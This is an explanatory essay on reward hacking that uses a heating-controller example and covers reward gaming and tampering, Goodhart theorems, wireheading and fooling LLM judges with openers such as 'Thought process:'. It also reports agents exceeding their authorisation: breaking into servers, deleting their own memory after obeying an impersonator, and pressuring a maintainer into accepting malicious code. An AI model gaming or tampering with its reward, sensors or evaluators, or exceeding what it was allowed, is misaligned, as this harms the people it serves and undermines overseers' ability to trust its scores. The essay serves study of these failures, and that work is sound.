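# Whether AI systems can be a threat to themselves: exploitation of their own methods and of connected environments

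## What it means for an AI system to be a threat to itself

Many AI systems learn by optimisation. A program tries things, its designers attach a score to the results, and over many trials the program shifts towards whatever scored higher. The score stands in for something people want, such as a warm house, a correct answer or a won game. Sometimes the program finds a way to raise the score that does nothing to achieve that goal, or even works against it. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is the main way an AI system can be a threat to itself. The system's own search for a higher score defeats the purpose for which people built it, even without an attacker.

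AI systems have exploited gaps between the score they optimise and its intended purpose in video games, in the training of language models and on at least one robot vacuum cleaner. This requires both a gap and an optimiser strong enough to find it. It is less certain how often both conditions occur together outside the laboratory, and much of the evidence for networked physical devices, such as heating and cooling systems, still comes from simulation.

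### A heating controller

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces the field's vocabulary with a thermostat, and a heating controller can illustrate the whole subject. The controller is the agent, which chooses actions. Its environment is everything it can sense or affect, which here means the heater, the rooms, and the thermostat on the hall wall. Every few minutes it receives the current reading, such as 65°F, and turns the heater on or off. The rule that links readings to actions is its policy. After each action it receives a reward, which is a number. In the textbook's version, the reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of a 70°F target and 0 otherwise.

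Training means trying actions and moving the policy towards the ones that brought more reward. At first the controller switches the heater at random and the temperature swings wildly. After many rounds it heats when the room is cold and stops when the room is warm. The designers write the reward, but the policy comes from training.

The controller's intended function is to keep the people in the flat comfortable, but its reward depends on one thermostat in the hall. This difference does no harm while the hall and the bedrooms warm up together. But suppose the controller can set each radiator separately, and the designers also deduct a little reward for fuel use. Then a policy that heats only the hall radiator earns almost all the available reward while leaving the bedrooms cold, even though the thermostat is accurate and the code runs as written.

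Engineers who build such controllers face this problem in practice. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller for the chilled-water valves that cool a hotel. Its reward gives comfort a weight of 0.4 and energy a weight of 0.6. The comfort penalty reaches its limit of −1 once a room is 2°C off target, so discomfort can lower the reward by at most 0.4 per step. If the designers also added a bonus of β(T − E) for using less energy, E, than a target, T, shutting the valve would bring energy use near zero and add about 0.6βT to the reward. Once βT passed two-thirds, shutting the valve would score higher than perfect comfort at the target consumption. Ali and colleagues anticipated this "degenerate optimum" and set β to zero. Their controller has so far run only in shadow mode, in which the software logs the valve positions it would choose while the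 building's existing system moves the valves, so the fix has not yet been tested in live control.

### Three things "itself" can mean

In the phrase "a threat to itself", "itself" might mean the system's intended function. It might also mean the machinery that trains and scores the system. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical board-game program that tampers with the sensor counting its points, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that an agent with broad access could compromise the infrastructure that hosts it. Or "itself" might mean the system's continued operation. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) points out that a robot can break its own hardware. Software can also damage itself. TechCentral.ie describes an agent that followed an impersonator's orders in a private chat channel,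 shut systems down and deleted its own saved memory.

These kinds of harm can easily occur separately. A heating controller that warms only the hall may run for years without a fault, and one that cracks the boiler may have kept everybody warm until then. A threat to itself mainly means a threat to the system's intended function, because damage to the scoring machinery or the hardware matters mostly for its effect on that function.

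### Accidents, attacks and a test

The impersonator in the chat channel raises a second question, namely where the harm comes from. Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, drew a line here, in a catalogue that Microsoft went on to use in its own software development. They list eleven intentional failures, in which an adversary sets out to subvert the system, and six unintentional ones, in which the system produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". Reward hacking heads the unintentional list. Security researchers have since become less strict about the division. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) puts reward hacking in the same table of threats as stolen credentials and injected commands. (An attacker can also be a learned agent, trained for nothing except to make another one fail.)

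Some cases never fitted the division well. Siva Kumar and colleagues classify the case of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter, as an attack. Hostile users supplied the bad conversations, but the damage lasted because of Tay's own method of learning from past conversations.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more instructive mixed case. The researchers were training a language model on reasoning questions. A second language model, the judge, compared each answer with a reference solution and returned yes or no, which became a reward of 1 or 0. In one run the training collapsed. The answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and consisted of openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", with no reasoning after them. The judge still returned yes. Training had exposed a flaw in the judge, with no attacker involved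 up to this point.

Zhao and colleagues then submitted such phrases from the training run to other judges, as an attacker would. "Thought process:" by itself won approval from two large open models in 60 to 90 per cent of cases. Bare punctuation fooled GPT-4o up to 35 per cent of the time. Some judges made far fewer errors. On one of the five question sets, no phrase fooled o1 or Claude 4 in more than about 4 per cent of cases. Retraining a judge on 20,000 empty openers, all marked wrong, brought its errors on the tested phrases close to zero, but many other phrases can be found. In *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), an automatic search restricted to sequences that a model in training could plausibly produce pushed false approvals above 90 per cent in 22 of 24 pairings of judge and dataset. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) treats the original phrases as attacks but notes that a model can also discover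 them unaided.

So the same flaw can serve an attacker or a training run, and what differs is who found it. This suggests a test. A system exploits itself when

- its own optimisation found the flaw,
- its measured score held or rose, and
- its intended function fell.

If the heating controller's thermostat jams at 70°F, the controller keeps receiving reward while the flat goes cold. This is an ordinary bug, because the controller did nothing to cause the jam. It would be self-exploitation if rapid switching caused the jam and training drifted towards rapid switching because it increased the reward. If a neighbour with the wifi password sends false readings of 70°F, the controller again receives reward while the flat goes cold, but this is an outside attack, because the controller's optimisation played no part. The policy that heats only the hall meets all the conditions for self-exploitation.

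The requirement that the function fall is meant to allow for ingenuity, because a surprising action is not necessarily a fault. Leike and colleagues mention move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. No human would have recommended the move, and it turned the game in AlphaGo's favour.

In practice, the hard part is showing that the function fell, because this takes a measurement separate from the score. Games often have one. Leike and colleagues reproduce a result from Atari games in which researchers trained a model to predict reward from human feedback, froze it, and then trained a new agent to maximise its predictions. The predicted score rose while the real game score fell sharply. A flat with one thermostat has no second measurement. Ali and colleagues try to provide one for their hotels, on the principle "verify with an instrument the system cannot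 touch". They use a separate statistical model, which takes no signal from the learned controller, to estimate how much energy the building would have used under its old controls. This model can check a claim about energy, but checking comfort would need another instrument.

### Reward gaming and reward tampering

Reward hacking covers two problems that need different fixes. Leike and colleagues described both in 2018, using names from earlier work. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a flaw in how the reward is specified but leaves the scoring process intact. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that computes or delivers the reward.

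Heating only the hall is gaming. If the thermostat accepted calibration commands over the home network, the controller could tamper by learning to send one that adds five degrees to every reading. Leike and colleagues write that an agent might interfere with the human feedback behind the reward, the observations that feed into it, the code that computes it or the memory that holds the result. In 2018 they thought the existing examples were "somewhat contrived". Their own example was Super Mario World, where a player can run arbitrary code from inside the game and so could, in theory, overwrite the score with a higher one.

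Gaming can be fixed with a better reward, such as one that also counts thermostats in the bedrooms. That doesn't help if the controller can recalibrate every thermostat in the flat. Preventing this takes security, which here means denying the controller permission to write to the sensors. The line between gaming and tampering is less clear when the controller manipulates a sensor's surroundings. If it runs hot water through a pipe behind the thermostat, the code and calibration are unchanged, but the reading no longer describes the hall. Leike and colleagues' list would count this as tampering because it corrupts an observation, though this is debatable.

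### From cleaning robots to AI hackers

Both kinds already appear in the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, which lists reward hacking as one of five practical problems related to accidents. Their running example is an office cleaning robot. If it earns reward for seeing no messes, it can close its eyes. If it earns reward for each mess it cleans, it can make more messes. If its designers reward the use of cleaning supplies because cleaning usually uses up bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain. Economists call this last pattern Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Amodei and colleagues came close to saying that a learning system contains its own opponent when they concluded that it has "an adversarial relationship with its reward function".

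"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argues that even careful designers will run into reward hacking, because its causes are too general for each case to be blamed on a careless designer. Sensors capture only part of the world, complicated systems have more bugs, and learned scoring models have blind spots. Theorists later defined reward hacking formally, in terms of when raising one reward can lower another.

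Schneier (2021), writing from a computer security perspective in *The Coming AI Hackers*, defined a hack as something that follows a system's rules while subverting their intent, as a tax loophole does. Not every mistake in the rules makes a hack possible. A typo in the 2017 US tax law left bereaved military families with bills of $10,000 or more, but nobody could use it to pay less tax, so it was a bug and not a vulnerability. Schneier worried that optimisers turn bugs into vulnerabilities without anybody asking them to. People may instruct an AI to hack something, or it may do so inadvertently, and Schneier judged the inadvertent case more dangerous "because we might never know it happened".

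The best example in Schneier's essay is a robot vacuum whose programmer wanted it to stop bumping into furniture and rewarded it for not triggering its bumper sensors. The vacuum learned to drive backwards, because it had no sensors on the back. Schneier conceded that most known cases came from simulated environments and called a world full of AI hackers "still a science-fiction problem", but that part of the essay is now dated.

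### The quarrel over "rogue"

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. Newport complained in *Has AI Gone Rogue?* that stories of agents "going rogue" had crowded out the more important story of the AI companies' finances.

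Others objected to the word "rogue". In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," and added that talk of rogues risks hiding the human decisions behind the incidents. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, quoted in Ahmed's *‘Going rogue’* (2026), said the agents were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". Ahmed objects that the language suits the companies, since a public that thinks of agents as autonomous will hold nobody responsible. Glyn Moody, in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), called the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism but still took the incidents seriously.

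Seth's version goes too far, because people set the agents' goal but not the means of reaching it. Scientific American reports that in some of the institute's runs, the agents exceeded their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, says that across the wider set of incidents, agents repeatedly took routes that their operators had not authorised.

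The complaint is stronger against "a threat to itself". The controller that heats only the hall has collected nearly all the available reward. The people in the bedrooms have suffered, not the controller, and the fault seems to lie with whoever wrote the reward. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, supply a philosophical basis for this view. They trace the failures of a type of software to errors in its design, and argue that badly designed software may well work "correctly for the unintended design". On this account, a reward-hacking controller works correctly for a design nobody wanted.

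The same paper suggests a reply, because Floridi and colleagues observe that artefacts are defined by what people design them to do. A screwdriver is for turning screws, and a heating controller is for keeping people warm. A controller that leaves people cold has therefore failed as a heating controller, whatever its score. That function belongs to the controller even though only people care about it. "Itself" need only refer to a system with a function in this sense, and the test for self-exploitation does not involve motives.

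As for blame, de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, dispute the claim that every software failure without a hardware cause is a design error. That claim assumes, among other things, that programmers completely control what their programs do. Their summary on the site Understanding Software, *Publication* (2025), concludes that there is generally no single answer to what failed or who could have anticipated it. They were writing about ordinary software, but the point seems stronger for a policy that training produced and no engineer wrote.

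The reply leaves open whose purpose sets the standard. Floridi and colleagues locate malfunction in the gap between the function a designer intended and the purpose a user experiences, and these can belong to different people. A hotel's owner, for example, wants lower bills, while its guests want cool rooms. A closed valve serves the owner, at least until the guests leave, so anyone who claims that the controller functions less well has to specify whose purpose they mean.

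## Theory: when optimising a measure works against its purpose

Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy in 1975, when the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for control purposes. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit Keith Hoskin with rewording it as a law about measures and targets, and Marilyn Strathern with popularising that wording. The law has exceptions. A thermostat reading, for example, is a measure that became a target, and most thermostats keep people warm. Theorists have tried to work out which targets fail, and after how much optimisation.

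### When two scores rank behaviour differently

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Write J₁(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect under one reward function, and J₂(π) for its total under another. The two rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies Π, if Π contains two policies π and π′ such that

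J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two policies π and π′ form a value inversion if π′ scores higher than π under one reward and lower under the other. If the set of policies contains no inversion, the rewards are unhackable, meaning that no change of policy within the set can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one.

This example uses invented numbers for a heating controller with one room, one temperature sensor and three possible policies. The true reward is the comfort of the people in the room, and the proxy reward comes from the sensor.

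| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A: heat the room | 90 | 85 |
| B: heat the air at the sensor | 40 | 95 |
| C: do nothing | 10 | 10 |

A and B form an inversion, because A is better for the people but B scores higher. If the controller cannot heat the air at the sensor, only A and C remain. Both rewards then favour A, and there is no inversion. The sensor and the scoring rule are the same in both cases, so hackability depends on what the controller can do as well as on the score.

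The definition covers reward gaming and also reward tampering, where an agent corrupts its own reward signal. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case in which the corrupted reward is the proxy and the uncorrupted reward is the true reward.

The paper's example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen shows how small the difference between a safe proxy and an unsafe one can be. Suppose each clean room is truly worth 1. Rewarding only the attic and the bedroom is safe, since the robot never gains proxy reward by making the house worse. If the designer rewards only the attic, the robot will prefer a clean attic to a clean bedroom and kitchen, although the owner would prefer the latter. Rounding can cause the same problem. A proxy that counts each room as 1 is safe if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but unsafe if the kitchen is worth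 3, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (truly worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone. Roughly, a designer can ignore details as long as all of them together matter less than any one thing the reward does count.

### Two theorems, one of them corrected

The first theorem in Skalse and colleagues' paper is that, on a rich enough set of policies, a proxy can be unhackable in only two ways. It can be trivial, which means that it gives every policy the same score and so never scores a worse one higher, or it can be equivalent to the true reward, which means that it ranks all the policies in the same order. A set is rich enough if it contains an open set, which is roughly one policy together with all the policies that act with slightly different probabilities.

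The heating controller illustrates why. Suppose policy B is replaced with D, which heats only the half of the room where the sensor hangs and has a true reward of 50 and a proxy reward of 80. Both rewards rank A above D and D above C, so these three policies contain no inversion. If the controller instead chooses at random each morning, following A on 60 per cent of days and C on the rest, it earns an average true reward of 58 and an average proxy reward of 55. This mixture is better than D for the people but has a much lower proxy reward. The inversion arises because the proxy ranks the three policies correctly but gets the sizes of the gaps between them wrong, which affects the averages.

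Skalse and colleagues use an argument of this kind for policies that can remember how the coin landed. Policies without memory need a longer proof. Each state and action has a visit count, which is how often a policy takes that action in that state, with later visits given less weight. The policy's value is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action, so it is linear in the reward. The proof relies on this linearity, because linear functions that never disagree on an open set must agree everywhere.

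The theorem still applies when a designer considers only policies that score close to the best possible, or only policies that act almost deterministically, because each of these sets contains an open set. A designer therefore can't avoid the result by assuming that a decent training method would never produce bad or erratic policies.

The second theorem is more encouraging. Skalse and colleagues argued that, on a finite set of policies, every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to that reward. For A, B and C, one such proxy scores A as 1 and both B and C as 0. It doesn't distinguish a warm sensor from a cold flat, but it never scores a worse policy above a better one.

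As first stated, the theorem required only two policies with different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that the visit counts must also not all lie on one line. Two points always lie on a line, so the original statement fails for every set of two policies. If A and C are the only policies available, a proxy must rank them as the true reward does (equivalent), in the opposite order (hackable) or as equal (trivial). The correction is small, and the rest of the proof stands.

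Even in its corrected form, the theorem is of limited help to a designer. It guarantees that some safe proxy exists, but the proof constructs that proxy from the true reward, which the designer could not write down.

### Connecting a new device

Under this definition, enlarging a set of policies can add inversions but never remove one, which matters for connected environments. Any two policies that formed an inversion in the original set still form one in the larger set. Each new policy also creates new pairs, some of which may be inversions.

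A newly connected device can therefore create a hack in a system that had none. A controller that can only run the radiator or leave it off has only policies A and C. If the owner then connects a small fan heater that happens to stand under the sensor, B becomes possible and the inversion between A and B appears, even though the reward, the sensor and the training method are unchanged. Denying the controller access to the fan heater removes both B and the inversion.

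The definition compares policies within one environment, but a new device changes the environment. Suppose the device is a window that opens by itself whenever the room passes 20°C. The controller never sends it a command, but under policy A the room now loses heat through the window. A's true reward might fall from 90 to 30 and its proxy reward from 85 to 60. If B still earns a true reward of 40 and a proxy reward of 95, B now scores higher on both, and the old inversion has gone, though only because A got worse. The argument about larger sets of policies therefore holds only if we value every policy, old and new, in the enlarged environment, where following an old policy means sending the same commands as before and none to the new device. If a device changes nothing while idle, the old values carry over, and connecting it can only add inversions.

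Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a related conclusion by counting the things that need checking. They assume that each tool an agent can use adds at least one aspect of quality to check, and that a fixed fraction α of the pairs of tools adds another, since two tools can go wrong together in ways that neither does alone. With T tools, this makes at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 things to check. If every pair interacts, the minimum is 15 for 5 tools and 210 for 20. Two checks per tool would cover 67 per cent of that minimum with 5 tools and 19 per cent with 20. Wang and Huang prove that coverage falls towards zero whenever checking effort grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

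The result depends on α staying fixed. That is doubtful in a home, where a doorbell, for example, has little to do with a boiler. If each new device interacts with only a few others, the number of interacting pairs grows about as fast as the number of devices, and the checks could keep up. The argument seems stronger where devices share a room, a power supply or a sensor.

### Worse than which alternative?

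Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, think that Skalse and colleagues' definition sets too strict a standard for proxies. Almost every practical reward is hackable by that standard, and so is the true reward with its sign reversed, which nobody would choose as a proxy. They want a definition that distinguishes a reasonable proxy that failed from one that was never reasonable.

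Their solution uses a reference policy, such as the way people behave now. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic example shows both parts of the definition. In a simulator, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers, and the true goal is short journeys. Average speed is a sensible proxy because, when humans drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. Cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the slip roads onto the motorway, so motorway traffic flowed freely while drivers queuing on the slip roads waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,300 under the human-like reference policy to about −57,000.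 It also fell below the reference level in all four of their other test environments, including an insulin-dosing simulator where the proxy overweighted the cost of insulin.

The two definitions can disagree about the heating controller. Assume that the correlation condition holds. The table cannot confirm this, because it gives only totals and the condition concerns individual states and actions. Policy B scores highest on the proxy and has a true reward of 40. This is reward hacking if the reference policy is A, which has a true reward of 90, but not if it is C, which provides no heating and has a true reward of 10. The inversion between A and B exists in both cases. An owner who compares B with an unheated room will see a success and may never learn that a better policy was available.

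A reference policy also makes a guarantee possible. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, if a new policy stays close enough to the reference policy, a rise in the proxy reward must bring a rise in the true reward. Let r be the correlation, let G be the gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations, and let χ² measure how far the new policy's visits to states and actions depart from those of the reference policy. Then the gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is at least

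(1/r) × (G − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

Keeping the bracketed term positive rules out reward hacking. In practice, designers do this by training on the proxy reward minus a penalty for straying from the reference policy. In the traffic simulator, training with the best such penalty brought the true reward to about −1,150, half as far below zero as the reference policy's. Training on the true reward itself reached about −930.

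The guarantee does not cover a policy that does anything the reference policy never does. If the reference policy was recorded before the fan heater was connected, the recording contains no examples of using the heater, so the guarantee does not cover any policy that switches it on. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the worst true reward consistent with the observed correlation. This reward can be arbitrarily bad for states and actions that the reference policy never visits, because the correlation does not constrain it there.

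### When the model of the world is wrong

In all these cases the score was at fault. A controller whose score has no faults can still go wrong if it plans with an imperfect model of its environment. Such a model, which researchers call a transition model or world model, gives the probability of each possible next state after each action. Suppose a heating controller learned its model in a mild autumn, and the model predicts that the flat will stay warm until morning without heating. In the model, switching off at midnight saves fuel without making the flat less comfortable, so this plan scores higher than heating through the night. In January the same plan leaves everybody cold by three in the morning. The plan fails because the model's forecast is wrong, even if the reward counts the temperature in every bedroom correctly.

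"Imperfect World Models are Exploitable" defines this failure by analogy with reward hacking. Keep the reward fixed, and let T be the true transition model and T′ the learned one. The two models are exploitable, relative to a task and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

This is again a value inversion, now between reality and the model.

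The proof of Skalse and colleagues' first theorem no longer works if transition models replace the rewards. It relies on the visit counts staying the same while the reward varies, which makes values linear in the reward. Changing the transition model changes the visit counts, since the same actions lead to different states, and the value then depends on the model non-linearly. A proof about rewards can also add, scale or negate them freely because they can be any numbers, but probabilities cannot be negative and must sum to one.

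The new proof instead considers small changes to a policy's action probabilities. If one such change raises the policy's value in reality and lowers it in the model, then a small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction give two policies that form an inversion. If no such change exists anywhere in an open set of policies, reality and the model agree about every small improvement there. The value of a policy is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, and the values of such a function in a small region determine its values everywhere. The agreement therefore extends to the whole policy set, so reality and the model are equivalent.

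It follows that a learned model is exploitable on any set of policies containing an open set, unless the model ranks all policies in exactly the right order, or either the model or reality is trivial on the set. As with rewards, considering only near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not help. The proof also yields Skalse and colleagues' first theorem as a special case.

The problems for rewards and for models differ when the set of policies is finite. For rewards, the corrected second theorem guarantees an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. "Imperfect World Models are Exploitable" gives a counterexample to any such guarantee for models, with two states, two actions and three policies. Under any model, one policy earns the maximum reward at every step, one earns nothing, and the third falls in between. Every model therefore ranks the three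 policies the same way, which makes it equivalent to the true model.

Exploitation is impossible in the counterexample because there is nothing to get wrong, so this is less alarming than it may sound. The paper gives no general rule for telling which finite sets are safe and leaves that as an open question.

Its practical contribution comes from a weaker requirement. Suppose a designer can live with small inversions and only wants to exclude those in which reality and the model each prefer their favourite by more than some amount ε. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1. Let δ be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the true and the modelled probabilities of what happens next. Then no inversion larger than ε exists as long as the controller plans no further ahead than

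H = ½ × [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

steps. "Steps" here means the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight a controller gives each step relative to the one before it. A γ of 0.9 gives a horizon of 10 steps.

With a model that is never wrong by more than one percentage point (δ = 0.01) and a tolerance of one step's full reward (ε = 1), the safe horizon is 11 steps, or just under an hour for a heating controller that acts every five minutes. To plan safely through an eight-hour night, the controller would need about 100 steps and a model a hundred times as accurate. Model errors accumulate with every step, so the horizon grows only with the square root of the accuracy.

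The formula gives a worst-case upper bound. For two badly mismatched pairs of models at γ = 0.9, the paper calculates that the largest actual inversions were 0.66 and 4.35, compared with upper bounds of 8.79 and 8.52. A harder problem is that δ covers every state and action, including those the system has never tried, so a designer who could measure it would have little need for the guarantee.

### How much optimisation is too much

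An optimiser usually starts with a poor policy and improves it gradually, so a little optimisation may help even where a lot does harm. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) study this in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, using a method called best-of-n. A language model writes n answers to a question, a proxy reward scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. Raising n increases the amount of optimisation without further training.

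The danger resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the prize most. Suppose a heating controller drafts n schedules at random and runs the one with the highest predicted sensor score. For 95 per cent of possible schedules, the score matches actual comfort, which is spread evenly between 0 and 0.95. The remaining 5 per cent score higher than all of these, but they do so by heating the sensor and provide no comfort. With one schedule, average comfort is 0.45. It peaks at 0.62 with four. With 20, there is a 64 per cent chance that the drafts include at least one sensor-heating schedule, which the controller will then choose, and average comfort falls to 0.32. With 50, it falls to 0.07, even though the average score of the chosen schedule keeps rising as n increases.

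In this example the hacking threshold is four. Khalaf and colleagues define it as the amount of optimisation beyond which the true reward falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. They prove that, for best-of-n and some related methods, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. It can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Their theorem allows steady improvement, although they describe the rise and fall as "inevitable".

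Majka and El-Mhamdi give conditions under which optimisation helps or harms in the long run. They treat a measure as the sum of the goal and an error, and ask what happens to the goal among cases with extremely high scores. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising with the score. When the two are independent and the goal has three times the error's variance, each extra point of score brings three quarters of a point of the goal. They call this benign, although the measure is almost useless for telling which case is better among the very highest scores.

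The outcome changes if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are not especially rare. An extreme score then nearly always results from an extreme error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) had already distinguished a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong form by making large errors more likely when the goal is low, and the goal then falls to its minimum as the score rises. Policy B has some of the same features. A radiator can warm a room only to a limited extent, while a fan heater can heat a nearby sensor to many degrees above room temperature, and heat directed at the sensor does not reach the people.

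Since the true reward changes direction at most once, the threshold is in principle easy to find by raising n until the true reward stops improving. But this requires samples of the true reward, because the proxy reward does not show where the threshold is. For the heating controller, sampling the true reward would mean asking the people in the room. Khalaf and colleagues could find the threshold in their experiments because they used a larger reward model in place of the true reward and trained small models on its judgements to serve as proxies. In some runs the true reward rose and then fell, and stopping at the threshold avoided the loss. Where a proxy disagreed with the larger model throughout, the best setting was no optimisation.

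### Whether training finds the inversion, and how much it costs

Theorems about inversions prove that a bad pair of policies exists, but not that training will move from the better policy to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues deliberately assume nothing about the path training takes, and write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". A controller might find policy A, earn its 85 points and never discover what the fan heater does to the sensor. Experiments are needed to measure how often training finds such exploits.

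Some inversions hardly matter, because the definition counts behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward as well as the reverse. Skalse and colleagues remark that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process, so it does no harm if the proxy undervalues doing so. The definition also ignores the size of the difference in true reward. Two policies with true rewards of 90 and 89.9 form an inversion, just as A and B do, if the proxy ranks them in the wrong order.

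Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that neither earlier definition distinguishes a small loss from a disaster. Hackability does not determine whether the resulting policy does any harm. Comparing a policy with a single reference policy, as Laidlaw and colleagues do, shows whether it is better or worse but gives no scale for judging the difference, and a policy that falls short of a very good reference may still be useful. For example, a robot that knocks over a vase leaves things worse than they would have been without it, but this is not a catastrophe.

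They therefore use two points of comparison. The baseline value, V₀, is what people would have had if nobody had deployed the agent. The orthogonal value, V⊥, is the value of a world whose course has nothing to do with what people want. Their illustration comes from the building game Minecraft. A player has spent a long time building a city, and the baseline is that city as the player goes on improving it. The orthogonal value is that of blocks arranged at random, which would contain no buildings, though also none of the giant spiders that a malicious agent might build for a player who fears them. An outcome of value V is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

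V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V₀.

At η = 1, the agent has undone everything that made the baseline better than a world indifferent to people.

For the heating controller, the answer depends on what it replaced. If the room had no heating before, the baseline is policy C's 10, and policy B's 40 is an improvement. If it replaced an old thermostat that earned a true reward of 80, and the orthogonal value is 0, policy B has lost half of the benefit, so η is 0.5, though the result is still only a cold room. The scale measures the share of a benefit that is lost, and how serious that loss is depends on what the benefit was. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this about a simple grid world in their paper, where even a fall to the orthogonal value would not seem catastrophic to anyone.

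## Theory: agents that can change their own reward, sensors or code

The heating controller could fool its sensor, but so far it has had no access to the program that turns readings into a score. Most of reinforcement learning likewise assumes that an agent can influence its reward by changing the state of the environment, but cannot alter the rule that converts states into rewards.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls such agents "dualistic", because they exist outside their environment and exchange only fixed signals with it. One example is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, so it cannot appear in any environment it considers.

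This picture is nearly accurate for a chess program, whose moves change only the board, but it is wrong for a heating controller whose reward is a number in the memory of another computer on the home network. If that computer accepts commands from the controller, writing a higher number into its memory is another action the controller can take, with an expected reward like any other.

Wireheading is an extreme form of reward tampering in which an agent acts directly on the channel that delivers its reward. The name comes from experiments with wires in animals' brains. Bill Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* cites Olds and Milner, who reported in 1954 that electrical stimulation of certain brain regions acted as a reward for rats.

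### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) formalizes this opportunity. It splits the environment into an inner environment, which is the real world, and a delusion box, which every observation passes through before it reaches the agent. The box runs a program d, which at first changes nothing. At each step the agent sends an ordinary action to the inner environment and also chooses the box's program. If the inner environment produces the observation o, the agent receives d(o). In the flat, the delusion box could be a thermostat that accepts calibration commands from the controller.

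Ring and Orseau then asked which agents would use the box, comparing four ideal agents that resemble AIXI but differ in what they value.

The reinforcement-learning agent values reward, which arrives as part of its observation. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box being there, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects without using the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth more than P, because if the box exists the agent can set its own reward to 1. Leaving the box alone is worth less than Pr̄ + (1 − P), a figure that generously allows a perfect reward in every world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

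P > 1/(2 − r̄).

A controller that earns a reward of 0.85 by heating the room will switch to the box by the time it is 87 per cent sure that the box exists. One that earns only 0.5 will switch by the time it is 67 per cent sure. The threshold rises with the reward for heating the room, but it stays below 100 per cent unless that reward is already the maximum.

The goal-seeking agent tries to reach a goal once, and the value of reaching it halves with every step of delay. The agent recognises the goal by its observations, which the box can forge. Suppose that heating the flat takes ten steps, while forging readings that count as a warm flat takes at least three. The agent will then use the box if P exceeds 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8 per cent.

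The prediction-seeking agent gains utility whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, so it programs the box to produce something predictable. The knowledge-seeking agent instead looks for observations that rule out as many of its hypotheses about the world as possible, and it learns nothing about the inner environment from output it programmed itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that only this agent would avoid constant use of the box, and suggest it may be the best basis for a general AI.

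A knowledge-seeking controller is an odd recommendation for someone who wants a warm flat, because it would have reason to try unusual combinations of valves and no reason to stop at a comfortable one. Hibbard makes a similar complaint in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), where he looks for a remedy that suits many kinds of human-designed agents.

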